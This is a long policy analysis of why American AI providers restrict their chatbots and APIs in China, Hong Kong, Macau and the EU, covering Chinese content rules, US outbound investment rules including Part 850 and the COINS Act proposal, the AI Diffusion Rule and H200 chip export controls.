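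A February 2024 technical standard shows what the assessment involves. Developers had to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on topics such as subversion and separatism, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. The model also could not refuse too many harmless questions about Chinese politics, history and culture. Developers who built a public service on another company's model had to choose a registered one, so a Chinese chatbot could not run openly on GPT-4.

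The measures also let the CAC arrange technical action against services from abroad that don't comply. China's internet filter, known as the Great Firewall, already blocks ChatGPT and most of Google's services. An American provider that wanted to serve the Chinese public would therefore have to censor its model to Chinese standards and win official approval, which no US frontier provider has publicly tried to do.

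But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A manufacturer in Shanghai that calls an American API to summarise its own maintenance records doesn't need to register anything, though it may have to follow China's rules on sending personal data abroad. The Chinese rules are therefore a poor explanation for OpenAI's 2024 block on API traffic, some of which came from businesses doing this kind of work, though they explain the absence of American chatbots well.

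Microsoft's October 2024 decision to stop serving individual developers on Azure but keep serving companies fits the same pattern. A provider following US export rules would have had no reason to treat the two differently.

The refusal to serve China therefore has different causes for different products. For public chatbots, Chinese law is an independent and sufficient cause. American worries about military use and copying may also be sufficient, in which case removing only one of these obstacles would change nothing. Chinese law leaves much more room for API sales to businesses, so the explanation there must come from the American side. Either the same worries motivate both the providers' refusals and US controls, or the providers are anticipating controls.

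### Hong Kong and Macau

Hong Kong helps to separate the two governments' influence, because US export rules treat it as part of China, while China's chatbot rules, the Interim Measures, apply only on the mainland. The Hong Kong government's guidance on generative AI is voluntary, and the city's internet is mostly outside the Great Firewall.

Several American chatbots work in Hong Kong, which is the clearest sign that the city has no local ban. Time Out's *Google's Gemini AI chatbot is finally available in Hong Kong* (2026) lists Microsoft Copilot, the search tool Perplexity and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI business. ChatGPT and Claude don't work there directly, so residents use Chinese chatbots or Poe, a service that resells access to many companies' models. As on the mainland, OpenAI refuses customers whom Microsoft accepts, even though Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models.

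Google changed its position on 16 March 2026, when it said it would open the Gemini web app to all users in Hong Kong, with the mobile version to follow, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). US export rules had not begun to treat the city differently. Google may have judged that the US government had become more tolerant, because BIS had relaxed its review of some chip exports to China two months earlier. However, chip rules had never stopped Google from offering a chatbot.

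Google's June list for the Gemini API still omitted Hong Kong, three months after the announcement about the app. The same page directs developers in unlisted countries to Vertex AI, the platform Google's cloud business uses to sell models to companies. If a US control had required Google to refuse Hong Kong, it would have applied to the chatbot as well as the API, so the difference looks more like a commercial or security judgement. Copying a model on a large scale is easier through an API, and Google learns more about a customer from a cloud contract, but Google hasn't said that either was the deciding reason.

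Providers also have local reasons for caution. In May 2024 a Hong Kong court banned people from broadcasting the protest song "Glory to Hong Kong" with intent to incite secession, and YouTube then blocked 32 videos of it for viewers in the city. Chatbot output is harder to block than a known video, because a company can't list in advance everything a chatbot might write about Hong Kong's politics. A company that doesn't want to face such orders could refuse to serve Hong Kong for this reason alone. This is a risk rather than a prohibition, though, and four American providers have accepted it.

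US export rules remain a plausible influence on OpenAI and Anthropic. BIS stopped treating Hong Kong separately from the mainland in 2020, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China still includes Hong Kong for export control purposes. A compliance department that used the US definition of China would exclude Hong Kong without making a separate decision about it. Macau fits this explanation especially well. It isn't in D:5, but BIS's recent AI rules name it alongside the D:5 countries, and it is missing from all three API and app lists in the table.

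Geography would produce the same result, because both cities border the mainland and have far more open internet connections. A provider trying to keep out mainland users could expect many of them to connect from either city. OpenAI and Anthropic may be acting on a worry they share with Washington, or restricting more than the rules now require in case BIS extends them to model access. The lists fit both explanations equally well. Caixin Global reported that the companies restricting Hong Kong had not publicly stated their reasons.

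US law doesn't require providers to exclude Hong Kong, since Google, Microsoft and others openly offer these services there. Hong Kong's government hasn't forbidden them either.

### The European Union

Companies have repeatedly launched AI products late in Europe, or left out features, because of European law. The table does not show these limits, since all 27 members of the European Union appear on all three lists and none is in D:5.

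The cause of ChatGPT's brief withdrawal from Italy in 2023 is unusually easy to identify. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, finding among other things that the company had no adequate legal basis for using such data to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It then explained its use of data more fully, let users object to training and added an age check, and it restored the service on 28 April. These changes met the regulator's main demands, and US rules stayed the same throughout.

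Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, took longer to reach Europe. In June 2024 Meta paused the launch there after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. The chatbot launched in Europe in March 2025 with text chat in six languages but without the image features that Americans had. The regulator had objected to the training, but Meta itself decided to hold back the chatbot.

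A month later Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. The licence withheld rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta had earlier blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe for a similar decision. The licence excludes customers by where they are based, much as BIS's chip rules do, but these customers are in allied countries and no US control required their exclusion.

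Competition law has had similar effects. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, and in September 2025 it launched live translation through its AirPods earphones, but not in the EU. Both times it cited the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to competitors. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the first delay as an admission that Apple's AI features would restrict competition. Apple was campaigning against the law, so it had a reason to exaggerate the law's role. It eventually released both products in the EU.

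Sometimes a provider offers its service in a country, but on different terms. A reply to Hinduja's *Why can't I use AI Studio yet?* on Google's developer forum quotes Google's terms, which say that developers who offer apps to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom may use only the paid version of the Gemini API. Privacy law is the obvious reason for the condition, since these countries have closely related privacy laws and Google's terms have allowed it to use material from the free version to improve its products.

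When Anthropic extended its Claude 2 chatbot to 95 countries in 2023, it included none in the EU and gave no reason, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT competitor Claude 2 launches in more countries*. The article suggests data privacy, language support or a shortage of computing power as possible reasons, and notes that Canada was missing too. European regulation is therefore only one possible explanation for the delay. US export controls are not a serious one, since they did not restrict offering a chatbot to people in France or Canada. All of these European cases have causes independent of US export controls, even where it is uncertain whether the cause was a law, a shortage or a company's wish to put pressure on lawmakers.

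## Limits on US investment in Chinese AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A provider can sell API access in a country without owning anything there. To offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, however, it would have to satisfy China's registration rules and would almost certainly need a local company to do so. Setting up that company is an investment, so the Treasury's outbound investment rules could keep an American provider out of part of the Chinese market.

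The current rules for investors took effect in January 2025. The Treasury proposed a much stricter version in October 2026, but that version is not binding until the Treasury issues a final rule.

### The 2023 order and the rules in force

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. According to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order arose from concern about the "intangible benefits" that often accompany US investments in Chinese companies and help those companies succeed. For example, a venture capital firm can introduce a start-up to customers, help it recruit engineers and make other investors take it seriously, which export controls on chips do not prevent.

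The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as its only country of concern, and covered chips, quantum technology and AI. It left the details to the Treasury, which published a full draft of the rules in June 2024 and a final version that November. The final rules took effect on 2 January 2025 and are known as Part 850, after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Part 850 applies to certain investments by US persons in Chinese companies that do certain kinds of work. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters or main place of business in China, or if it exists under Chinese law. A company anywhere also counts if Chinese citizens or companies hold at least half of its shares, votes or board votes. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program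 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the example of a company outside China with ten directors, six of whom are Chinese citizens.

The rules cover purchases of shares and of debt that can be converted into shares, and loans that give the lender a share of the profits or a seat on the board. They also cover joint ventures, new or expanded operations in China and some stakes in foreign funds. Publicly traded shares are exempt, as are stakes of up to $2 million held as a limited partner (a passive investor in a fund).

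Part 850, which the US Treasury Department issued in 2024, bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI exclusively for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or that intend their AI for such use. It also bans investment in developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The limit is 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, according to Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*.

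US investors may invest in a middle group of Chinese AI companies but must notify the Treasury. This group includes developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations and of AI that has military, intelligence or surveillance uses as well as other uses. It also includes companies that intend their AI for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) or the control of robots. The rules prohibit these deals if the Chinese company is on certain US government lists, such as BIS's Entity List of companies that exporters need special licences to supply. The rules do not cover investment in other AI developers, such as a start-up with a small translation model.

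If a company develops a model by distillation, transferring knowledge from another model, the Treasury's guidance adds together the operations used to train both. A Chinese company that distilled a small model from a large American one could therefore pass the 10²⁵-operation limit with very little training of its own. An investor would rarely know how many operations were used to train the American model and would have to estimate the number.

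Unlike BIS, which reviews export licence applications, the Treasury doesn't review deals in advance, so investors have to decide for themselves which group a company belongs to. They must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and the Treasury can treat an investor who didn't ask as if it had known the answer. When the rules took effect, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater.

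The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, for both chips and AI. That rate was less than a fifth of the roughly 318 a year it had expected in 2024. Investors may have lost interest in Chinese technology, chosen exempt deals or failed to report. In July 2026 the Treasury fined one company $200,000 for failing to report that a subsidiary had put $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

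### Benchmark's investment in Manus

The best-known test of Part 850 came within four months of the rule taking effect. In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Manus's product was an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a market and writing up the results. On 9 May the news site Semafor reported that the Treasury was examining the investment.

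Part 850 covers companies that "develop" AI, meaning they work on it at any stage before serial production, including design and "substantive modification". A company that builds a product on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it substantively modifies the model itself. Manus ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, but it also used versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further on additional data. Benchmark's duty to notify the Treasury therefore depended on whether this fine-tuning counted as substantive modification, and on how many computing operations had been used to train the original models.

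Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the deal after the move. In principle, the move should have made little difference, because Part 850 applies to the facts when a deal is completed, and a company mostly owned by Chinese citizens still counts as Chinese in Singapore. But a company can bring in enough non-Chinese shareholders to reduce Chinese ownership below half, and outsiders can find it hard to establish where a start-up is really run from.

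### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

On 18 December 2025, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) gave the programme, which had rested on emergency powers, a basis in statute. The Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It had no immediate effect on investors, because Part 850 remains in force until the Treasury replaces it (HSF Kramer, *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026).

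According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury must issue rules on notification within 450 days, by 13 March 2027. The Act permits the Treasury to ban investments but does not require it to. It lists AI among both the technologies in which the Treasury may prohibit investment and those in which investment requires notification, so Congress left the choice between the two to the Treasury.

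The Treasury's proposal of 22 October 2026 would create a new Part 851 and ban covered investment in any covered company that develops any AI system, whatever the system's size or purpose. It would also remove the notification group for AI. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence", but National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the ban isn't limited to frontier systems.

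The definition of "develop" would also broaden. A company would count as a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of another company's model, for example by building an agent on top of it. A holding company that gives only high-level direction to an affiliate's AI work would also count, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The only express exception is for companies that use an off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes. They could fine-tune it for their own staff without becoming developers.

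The table shows how US investment rules would treat an American venture fund's private purchase of shares in each of six hypothetical Chinese companies, none of which is on a US government list.

| Chinese company | Part 850, in force | Part 851, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train | Banned | Banned |
| Laboratory with a general-purpose model that took 10²⁴ operations | Notify | Banned |
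| Maker of AI that controls factory robots | Notify | Banned |
| Start-up with its own small translation model | Outside the rules | Banned |
| Start-up that builds a sales agent on another company's unmodified model | Outside the rules | Banned |
| Furniture factory that fine-tunes a bought-in model for its own office | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

Manus would be easier to classify under the proposal because its agent extended the capability of other companies' models, so the extent of its fine-tuning wouldn't matter. Being based in Singapore would also do less to keep it outside the rules. The proposal covers any company whose management a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise, even if that person owns less than half of it. It also counts the place where a company conducts its main business activities as a principal place of business. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury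 probably wrote that change to prevent a repeat of the Manus case.

KSAT reported that the proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Holland & Knight reads the exception for smaller investments as covering only deals that need notification, in which case a $40,000 investment in a Chinese AI start-up would still be illegal. The rule would not apply to past investments. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026), it would cover new investments in companies that an investor already partly owns, unless the investor had made a binding commitment earlier.

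The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the final rule may differ. The Treasury says it "particularly welcomes feedback" on its approach to AI. Trade negotiations may also affect the final rule, because President Trump and President Xi have extended their trade truce into January.

### A provider that opens a business in China

Suppose an invented American provider, Calloway, wants to offer its chatbot in mainland China. Its model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. China caps foreign ownership at 50% in many internet businesses that need a telecoms licence, although pilot schemes in a few cities relax the cap. Calloway therefore plans a 50–50 joint venture in Shanghai with a Chinese cloud company.

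Part 850 covers a joint venture with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world, so registering it in Singapore would not take it outside the rules. Coverage depends on whether Calloway knows that the venture will develop the kinds of AI the rules cover. A venture that only resells access to a model on Calloway's own servers abroad doesn't develop AI. The Treasury's guidance says that buying an item or service doesn't by itself count as engaging in a covered activity.

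But a public chatbot would have to pass China's security assessment, and the venture might retrain the model to refuse the political questions it is required to refuse. The Treasury gives removing a model's safeguards as an example of a substantive modification. This retraining is a comparable change, so the venture would probably become a developer. The operations used in the original training would then count toward the computing threshold, and Part 850 would ban the deal. Calloway might avoid the ban by having its engineers in California do the retraining and supply the venture with a finished service.

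That solution looks much weaker under the proposal. "Develop" would include conceptual input and work through or with affiliates, so a venture that told Calloway's engineers how the chatbot should behave in China could be a developer. Building an agent for Chinese shops on top of the model would also count as development. Using a smaller model wouldn't help Calloway, because the proposal has no compute threshold. Calloway could still argue that a venture that only resold the unchanged service developed nothing, but this would be a narrow business and the Treasury might disagree.

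A wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai would not solve the problem, because the rules treat it as a Chinese company. Leasing an office there is a covered transaction if Calloway knows or plans that the lease will result in a Chinese company that does covered AI work. The Treasury would look for evidence of this in business plans and board presentations. Covington's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) concluded from these provisions that the rules in effect regulate what American companies can do in China. The rules don't stop Calloway from opening an ordinary sales office.

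Companies that were already in China have more freedom. Part 850 exempts dealings between an American company and a foreign company it controls if the dealings support work outside the rules or maintain covered work that began before 2 January 2025. In an example from the Treasury's guidance, an American parent lends money to its Chinese subsidiary to get it through a market downturn. The loan gives the parent an interest in the subsidiary's profits, but it is exempt because the subsidiary's covered work began before the cut-off. The COINS Act would move the cut-off to the date when the new rules take effect.

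Calloway couldn't use this exemption, because it has no business in China yet. The joint venture wouldn't qualify later either if Calloway held exactly half of the votes, since control normally means more than half. China's ownership cap therefore pushes American providers towards a structure that the US exemption doesn't cover.

### Why an API sale is different

If Calloway instead sells API access to a manufacturer in Shenzhen, that isn't an investment, because the manufacturer pays for each token and Calloway gets no shares, board seat or claim on profits. Under the Treasury's 2024 guidance, licensing, consulting and procurement contracts fall outside Part 850 unless the parties use them to evade it. The guidance doesn't mention API sales by name, but they are the same kind of contract. National Law Review reports that the Treasury takes the same general view of such contracts in the new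 proposal.

The contract can become part of an investment, however. If Calloway gave a Chinese start-up free API use in return for shares, it would be acquiring equity, which the rules cover. The proposal would also exempt contracts that are secondary to an investment, except those that transfer technology or technical knowledge. A contract that let a joint venture use Calloway's model might therefore be scrutinized along with the venture. The Treasury has asked for comments on what "contractual arrangements" should include.

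The proposal could still affect API sales indirectly. A Chinese start-up that built a commercial agent on Calloway's API would count as an AI developer, and American venture funds could no longer buy its shares privately. Calloway could legally keep selling to it, but some such start-ups would have less money to spend on API access. Others might move abroad, as Manus did, or take money from investors elsewhere.

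### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government intervened in the sale of Manus even though the company had moved to Singapore. The US Treasury had already looked into whether an American investor could lawfully buy a small stake in Manus. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the whole company for more than $2 billion. The following month China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April 2026 the country's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

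Press reports that month said Chinese agencies had also told leading AI start-ups to refuse American money unless the government approved it. Each government fears that investment will carry technology and talent to the other country. Rhodium Group describes China as building up its own outbound restrictions alongside the American ones.

Both the US and China can stop a deal by a provider in Calloway's position, because China can also review foreign investment on national security grounds. Even if the Treasury withdrew its proposal and repealed Part 850, Calloway would still need Chinese approval.

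### The case for the rules and the objections

Supporters of the rules argue that money and know-how can help a foreign military as much as equipment can. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told KSAT that capital can speed up militarily relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), supporters also say that Beijing encourages or requires American companies to hand technology to Chinese competitors, and that the United States needs new measures to counter this. Companies can transfer technology through joint ventures, which helps to explain why the rules cover them.

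Opponents reply that sanctions and export controls can already deal with these risks. This argument is convincing when a Chinese company needs American chips or is on a sanctions list. It is weaker for Manus, because Benchmark exported nothing and sanctions don't usually target companies like Manus.

A more difficult objection is that European or Gulf funds can still invest in the Chinese start-ups that American funds can't, so the start-ups get their money anyway. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury shares this concern about biotechnology, where American drug companies could lose access to Chinese research that European companies could still buy. The proposal would also require American executives at foreign companies to notify the Treasury personally of some deals they direct, which could make foreign companies reluctant to employ them.

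The COINS Act directs the Treasury to encourage allies to adopt similar rules, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to press for this in trade deals. Part 850 already allows the Treasury to exempt some transactions involving countries with comparable rules. Some commenters on the 2024 draft doubted that the exemption would work. They warned that it could favour foreign competitors with weaker home rules, and that it would benefit too few companies to persuade a government to act. Until allies adopt similar rules, the US can deny Chinese start-ups American investors' help more easily than it can deny them money. Denying that help has some effect if American investors bring better connections than their rivals, which is probably true of a firm like Benchmark but not of every American fund.

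The breadth of the AI ban is harder to defend, partly because the Treasury argued against covering the whole AI sector two years earlier, in 2024. It estimated then that the economic impact would be "significantly greater" than that of its narrower rules, and said it wanted to avoid capturing AI for ordinary commercial use. The Treasury now argues that no single measure can distinguish advanced models and that end uses have become harder to isolate. Distillation supports the first point, because it lets a company build a capable model with little training of its own. But the difficulty of identifying the most dangerous models is a weaker reason to ban investment in products that clearly aren't among them, such as a translation app.

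The Treasury could have kept the notification requirement for investments in such companies. In 2024 it said that notifications would show the government how much money was going into which technologies and inform later policy. A complete ban would end that source of information about AI investment. The COINS Act also says the Treasury should, as far as practicable, choose the least burdensome option that achieves its aims. National Law Review expects the flat ban to draw substantial comment.

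A flat ban would not cut Chinese AI companies off from American money either, because the outbound rules make an exception for publicly traded shares. Americans can buy shares in Zhipu AI, for example, which listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Defenders of the exception can argue that small shareholders don't help run the company, so their investment doesn't bring intangible benefits. The exception doesn't cover investments that bring rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders.

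### Which relation fits

Some companies refuse to sell API access to China, but the outbound rules have not required this, because neither Part 850 nor the proposal treats an ordinary sale as an investment. OpenAI's policy of not serving China also predates the executive order.

Since January 2025, Part 850 has probably barred American providers from joint ventures or subsidiaries that adapt a large model for the Chinese public. The proposal would extend the bar to models of any size. No US frontier provider is known to have planned such a business and dropped it because of the rules. A provider might now hold back in anticipation of the final rule, since it would be unwise to sign a joint venture agreement before March 2027, but none has publicly given this as its reason.

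The investment rules and providers' refusal to sell API access are best described as having a shared cause. The US government worries that American money will strengthen Chinese AI with military uses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have expressed similar worries about their models. Chinese law is a separate reason that American chatbots are not available to the mainland public.

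## The AI Diffusion Rule and the loosening of chip controls, 2025 to 2026

While the United States was tightening its rules on investment in China, it first expanded its chip export controls and then loosened them. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to nearly the whole world. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce that extension, and in January 2026 it made some powerful chips easier to sell to China. If American AI companies were refusing customers because of these controls, one would expect them to have relaxed their own restrictions as the controls eased.

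### Three groups of countries

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country and set different terms for three groups of countries.

Eighteen allies got the easiest terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could buy the chips without a licence. In return, they had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from other countries, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model, without BIS's permission.

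BIS kept its existing near-ban for Country Group D:5 and Macau. The remaining countries fell into a middle group. Euronews (2025) reported 120 affected countries, though counting every UN member outside the other two groups gives about 150.

Each middle-group country could import chips with a combined 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converts this to just under 50,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the standard for AI work. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards.

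The rule allowed some exports beyond the cap. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. BIS could double the cap for a country whose government promised to protect the chips. A data-centre company that passed a security review could install far more, rising to about 320,000 H100s per country by 2027. BIS set these limits to keep such companies' computing power about 12 months behind the level needed to train the most advanced models.

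### What the rule meant for an AI provider

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, under classification number (ECCN) 4E091 on BIS's control list. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the Treasury's outbound rules ban investment in a Chinese developer.

BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, because nobody would have a reason to steal weights worse than those they could download. The threshold for control would therefore have risen whenever a better open-weight model came out.

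The control also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US rules. A company in the United Arab Emirates that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Egypt, unless it published them. CSIS argues that this gave middle-group countries a reason to develop open models, where Chinese companies were already prominent.

Suppose Calloway, the invented American provider that wanted a joint venture in Shanghai, uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a new closed model that is better than any open-weight one. The rule would have treated its plans as follows.

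| What Calloway wants to do | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Sell API access to a bank in Warsaw | No new restriction |
| Sell API access to a factory in Shenzhen | No new restriction |
| Store the weights on its own servers in Warsaw | No licence if the site meets security conditions |
| Give a copy of the weights to a Japanese company in Osaka | No licence if the site meets security conditions |
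| Give a copy of the weights to a Polish company in Warsaw | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Store the weights in Shanghai | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Let a foreign engineer on its California staff work with the weights | No licence under this control |

BIS treated weights more strictly than API access because a thief who copies the weights can use them indefinitely and can more easily remove the model's safeguards. BIS expected APIs to give people around the world access to the best American models, and wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on API access. The rule may even have given providers more reason to sell API access in countries such as Poland and India, since it made transferring weights there much harder.

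Providers also need servers to run their models, and servers near customers respond faster. The rule let trusted American companies apply for a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, instead of seeking a licence for each chip shipment. These companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined. They could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

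These limits were easy to meet for a company that already did most of its computing at home. CSIS cites estimates that the United States had over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity. But Oracle, an American cloud company, would probably have exceeded the 7% limit with its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

### Allies in the middle group

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, notes that the middle group included Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and every country that had joined the EU since 2004. The group contained 19 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland.

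Some of the anger was about status. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, complained that the United States had not counted his country among its most trusted allies, and thought this would harm Poland, according to a translation in Small Wars Journal (2025). Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the decision "thoughtless and harmful" in AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025) and said allies should cooperate more on AI.

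The European Commission objected because the rule divided the EU's single market. A German company that bought chips under the rule's terms for US allies could not pass them to a Polish company without BIS's permission. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the Commission said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

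To include a country in the allied group, BIS required its government to have measures against diversion of the technology and its companies to be likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. CSIS suspects that countries such as Poland were left out because their export enforcement was too weak. That is a reasonable concern, since smugglers look for weak customs enforcement, even in friendly countries. But it does not explain why Poland should have had the same fixed limit as Yemen.

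Defenders of the caps replied that few middle-group countries would have built enough data centres to reach them. CSIS answers that this understates the damage to countries with large plans, such as Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. It adds that telling a country it is unlikely to succeed is different from forbidding it to try. However, the rule would have helped buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who already needed a licence for any advanced chip, by letting them import small quantities without one.

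### Commerce drops the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Duda and Tsahkna had made similar points. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

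*Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), by the law firm Steptoe, says the rule "would have imposed" the control on model weights, because the announcement came before anyone had to comply with it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until its formal repeal in November 2026, so a cautious company could have worried for 18 months that officials would change their minds.

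Commerce left the controls on China in place. On the same day, it warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips and said a replacement rule would follow. For the middle group, chip policy became part of trade talks. That August, the EU agreed to a trade deal that included $40 billion of American AI chips and security standards to stop the technology from leaking to countries of concern, as Bermingham reported in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (2025).

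### The H200 rule

The US government also eased its limits on chip sales to China after first tightening them. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, and around the middle of the year it let sales resume. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

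In January 2026, BIS issued a rule to put this into effect, moving the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory speed is also below a set limit. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 TPP at which a chip automatically falls into BIS's most tightly controlled class.

An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed to fill them. It can ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says.

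The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. This check covers people who rent the chips from a Chinese data centre, but not people in China who use an American company's model on servers abroad.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS still presumes denial of licenses to ship it directly from Taiwan to China. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before exporting them. The government imposed a 25% tariff on such imports the same week, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026), which gives the government a share of each sale.

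The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese-owned companies outside China. ByteDance would therefore have a better chance of approval if it applied for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### What Nvidia has sold

Nvidia took orders from Chinese customers soon after the rule came out and restarted production of the H200, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). At that point it had approval for only a small number of chips and had earned no revenue from them. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that none had received any chips because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Beijing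 wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and reportedly worried that chips passing through the United States could contain hidden vulnerabilities.

Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from its Hopper family to China, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers the whole family, so revenue from the H200 alone is unknown. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

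On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not say why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the Trump administration had tightened its chip rules a day earlier, but Beijing's import limits could also explain the decision.

The US loosening therefore had less effect than seemed likely, even on chips. After Washington removed much of its own restrictions, the Chinese government's restrictions became the more important obstacle.

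### Whether providers relaxed their restrictions

Chip controls and access to models had already moved in opposite directions before 2025. In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to more countries. That same year, Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to users in 95 countries, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries*.

| Change in US chip policy | Direction | What providers did |
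|---|---|---|
| October 2023: BIS extends chip controls to more countries | Tighter | Anthropic opened Claude to 95 countries in 2023 |
| January 2025: BIS issues the Diffusion Rule | Tighter | No provider is known to have left a middle-group country |
| May 2025: Commerce drops enforcement | Looser | OpenAI kept its China block; Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies that September |
| January 2026: BIS eases review of H200 sales to China | Looser | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed closed to China; Google opened its Gemini web app in Hong Kong in March |

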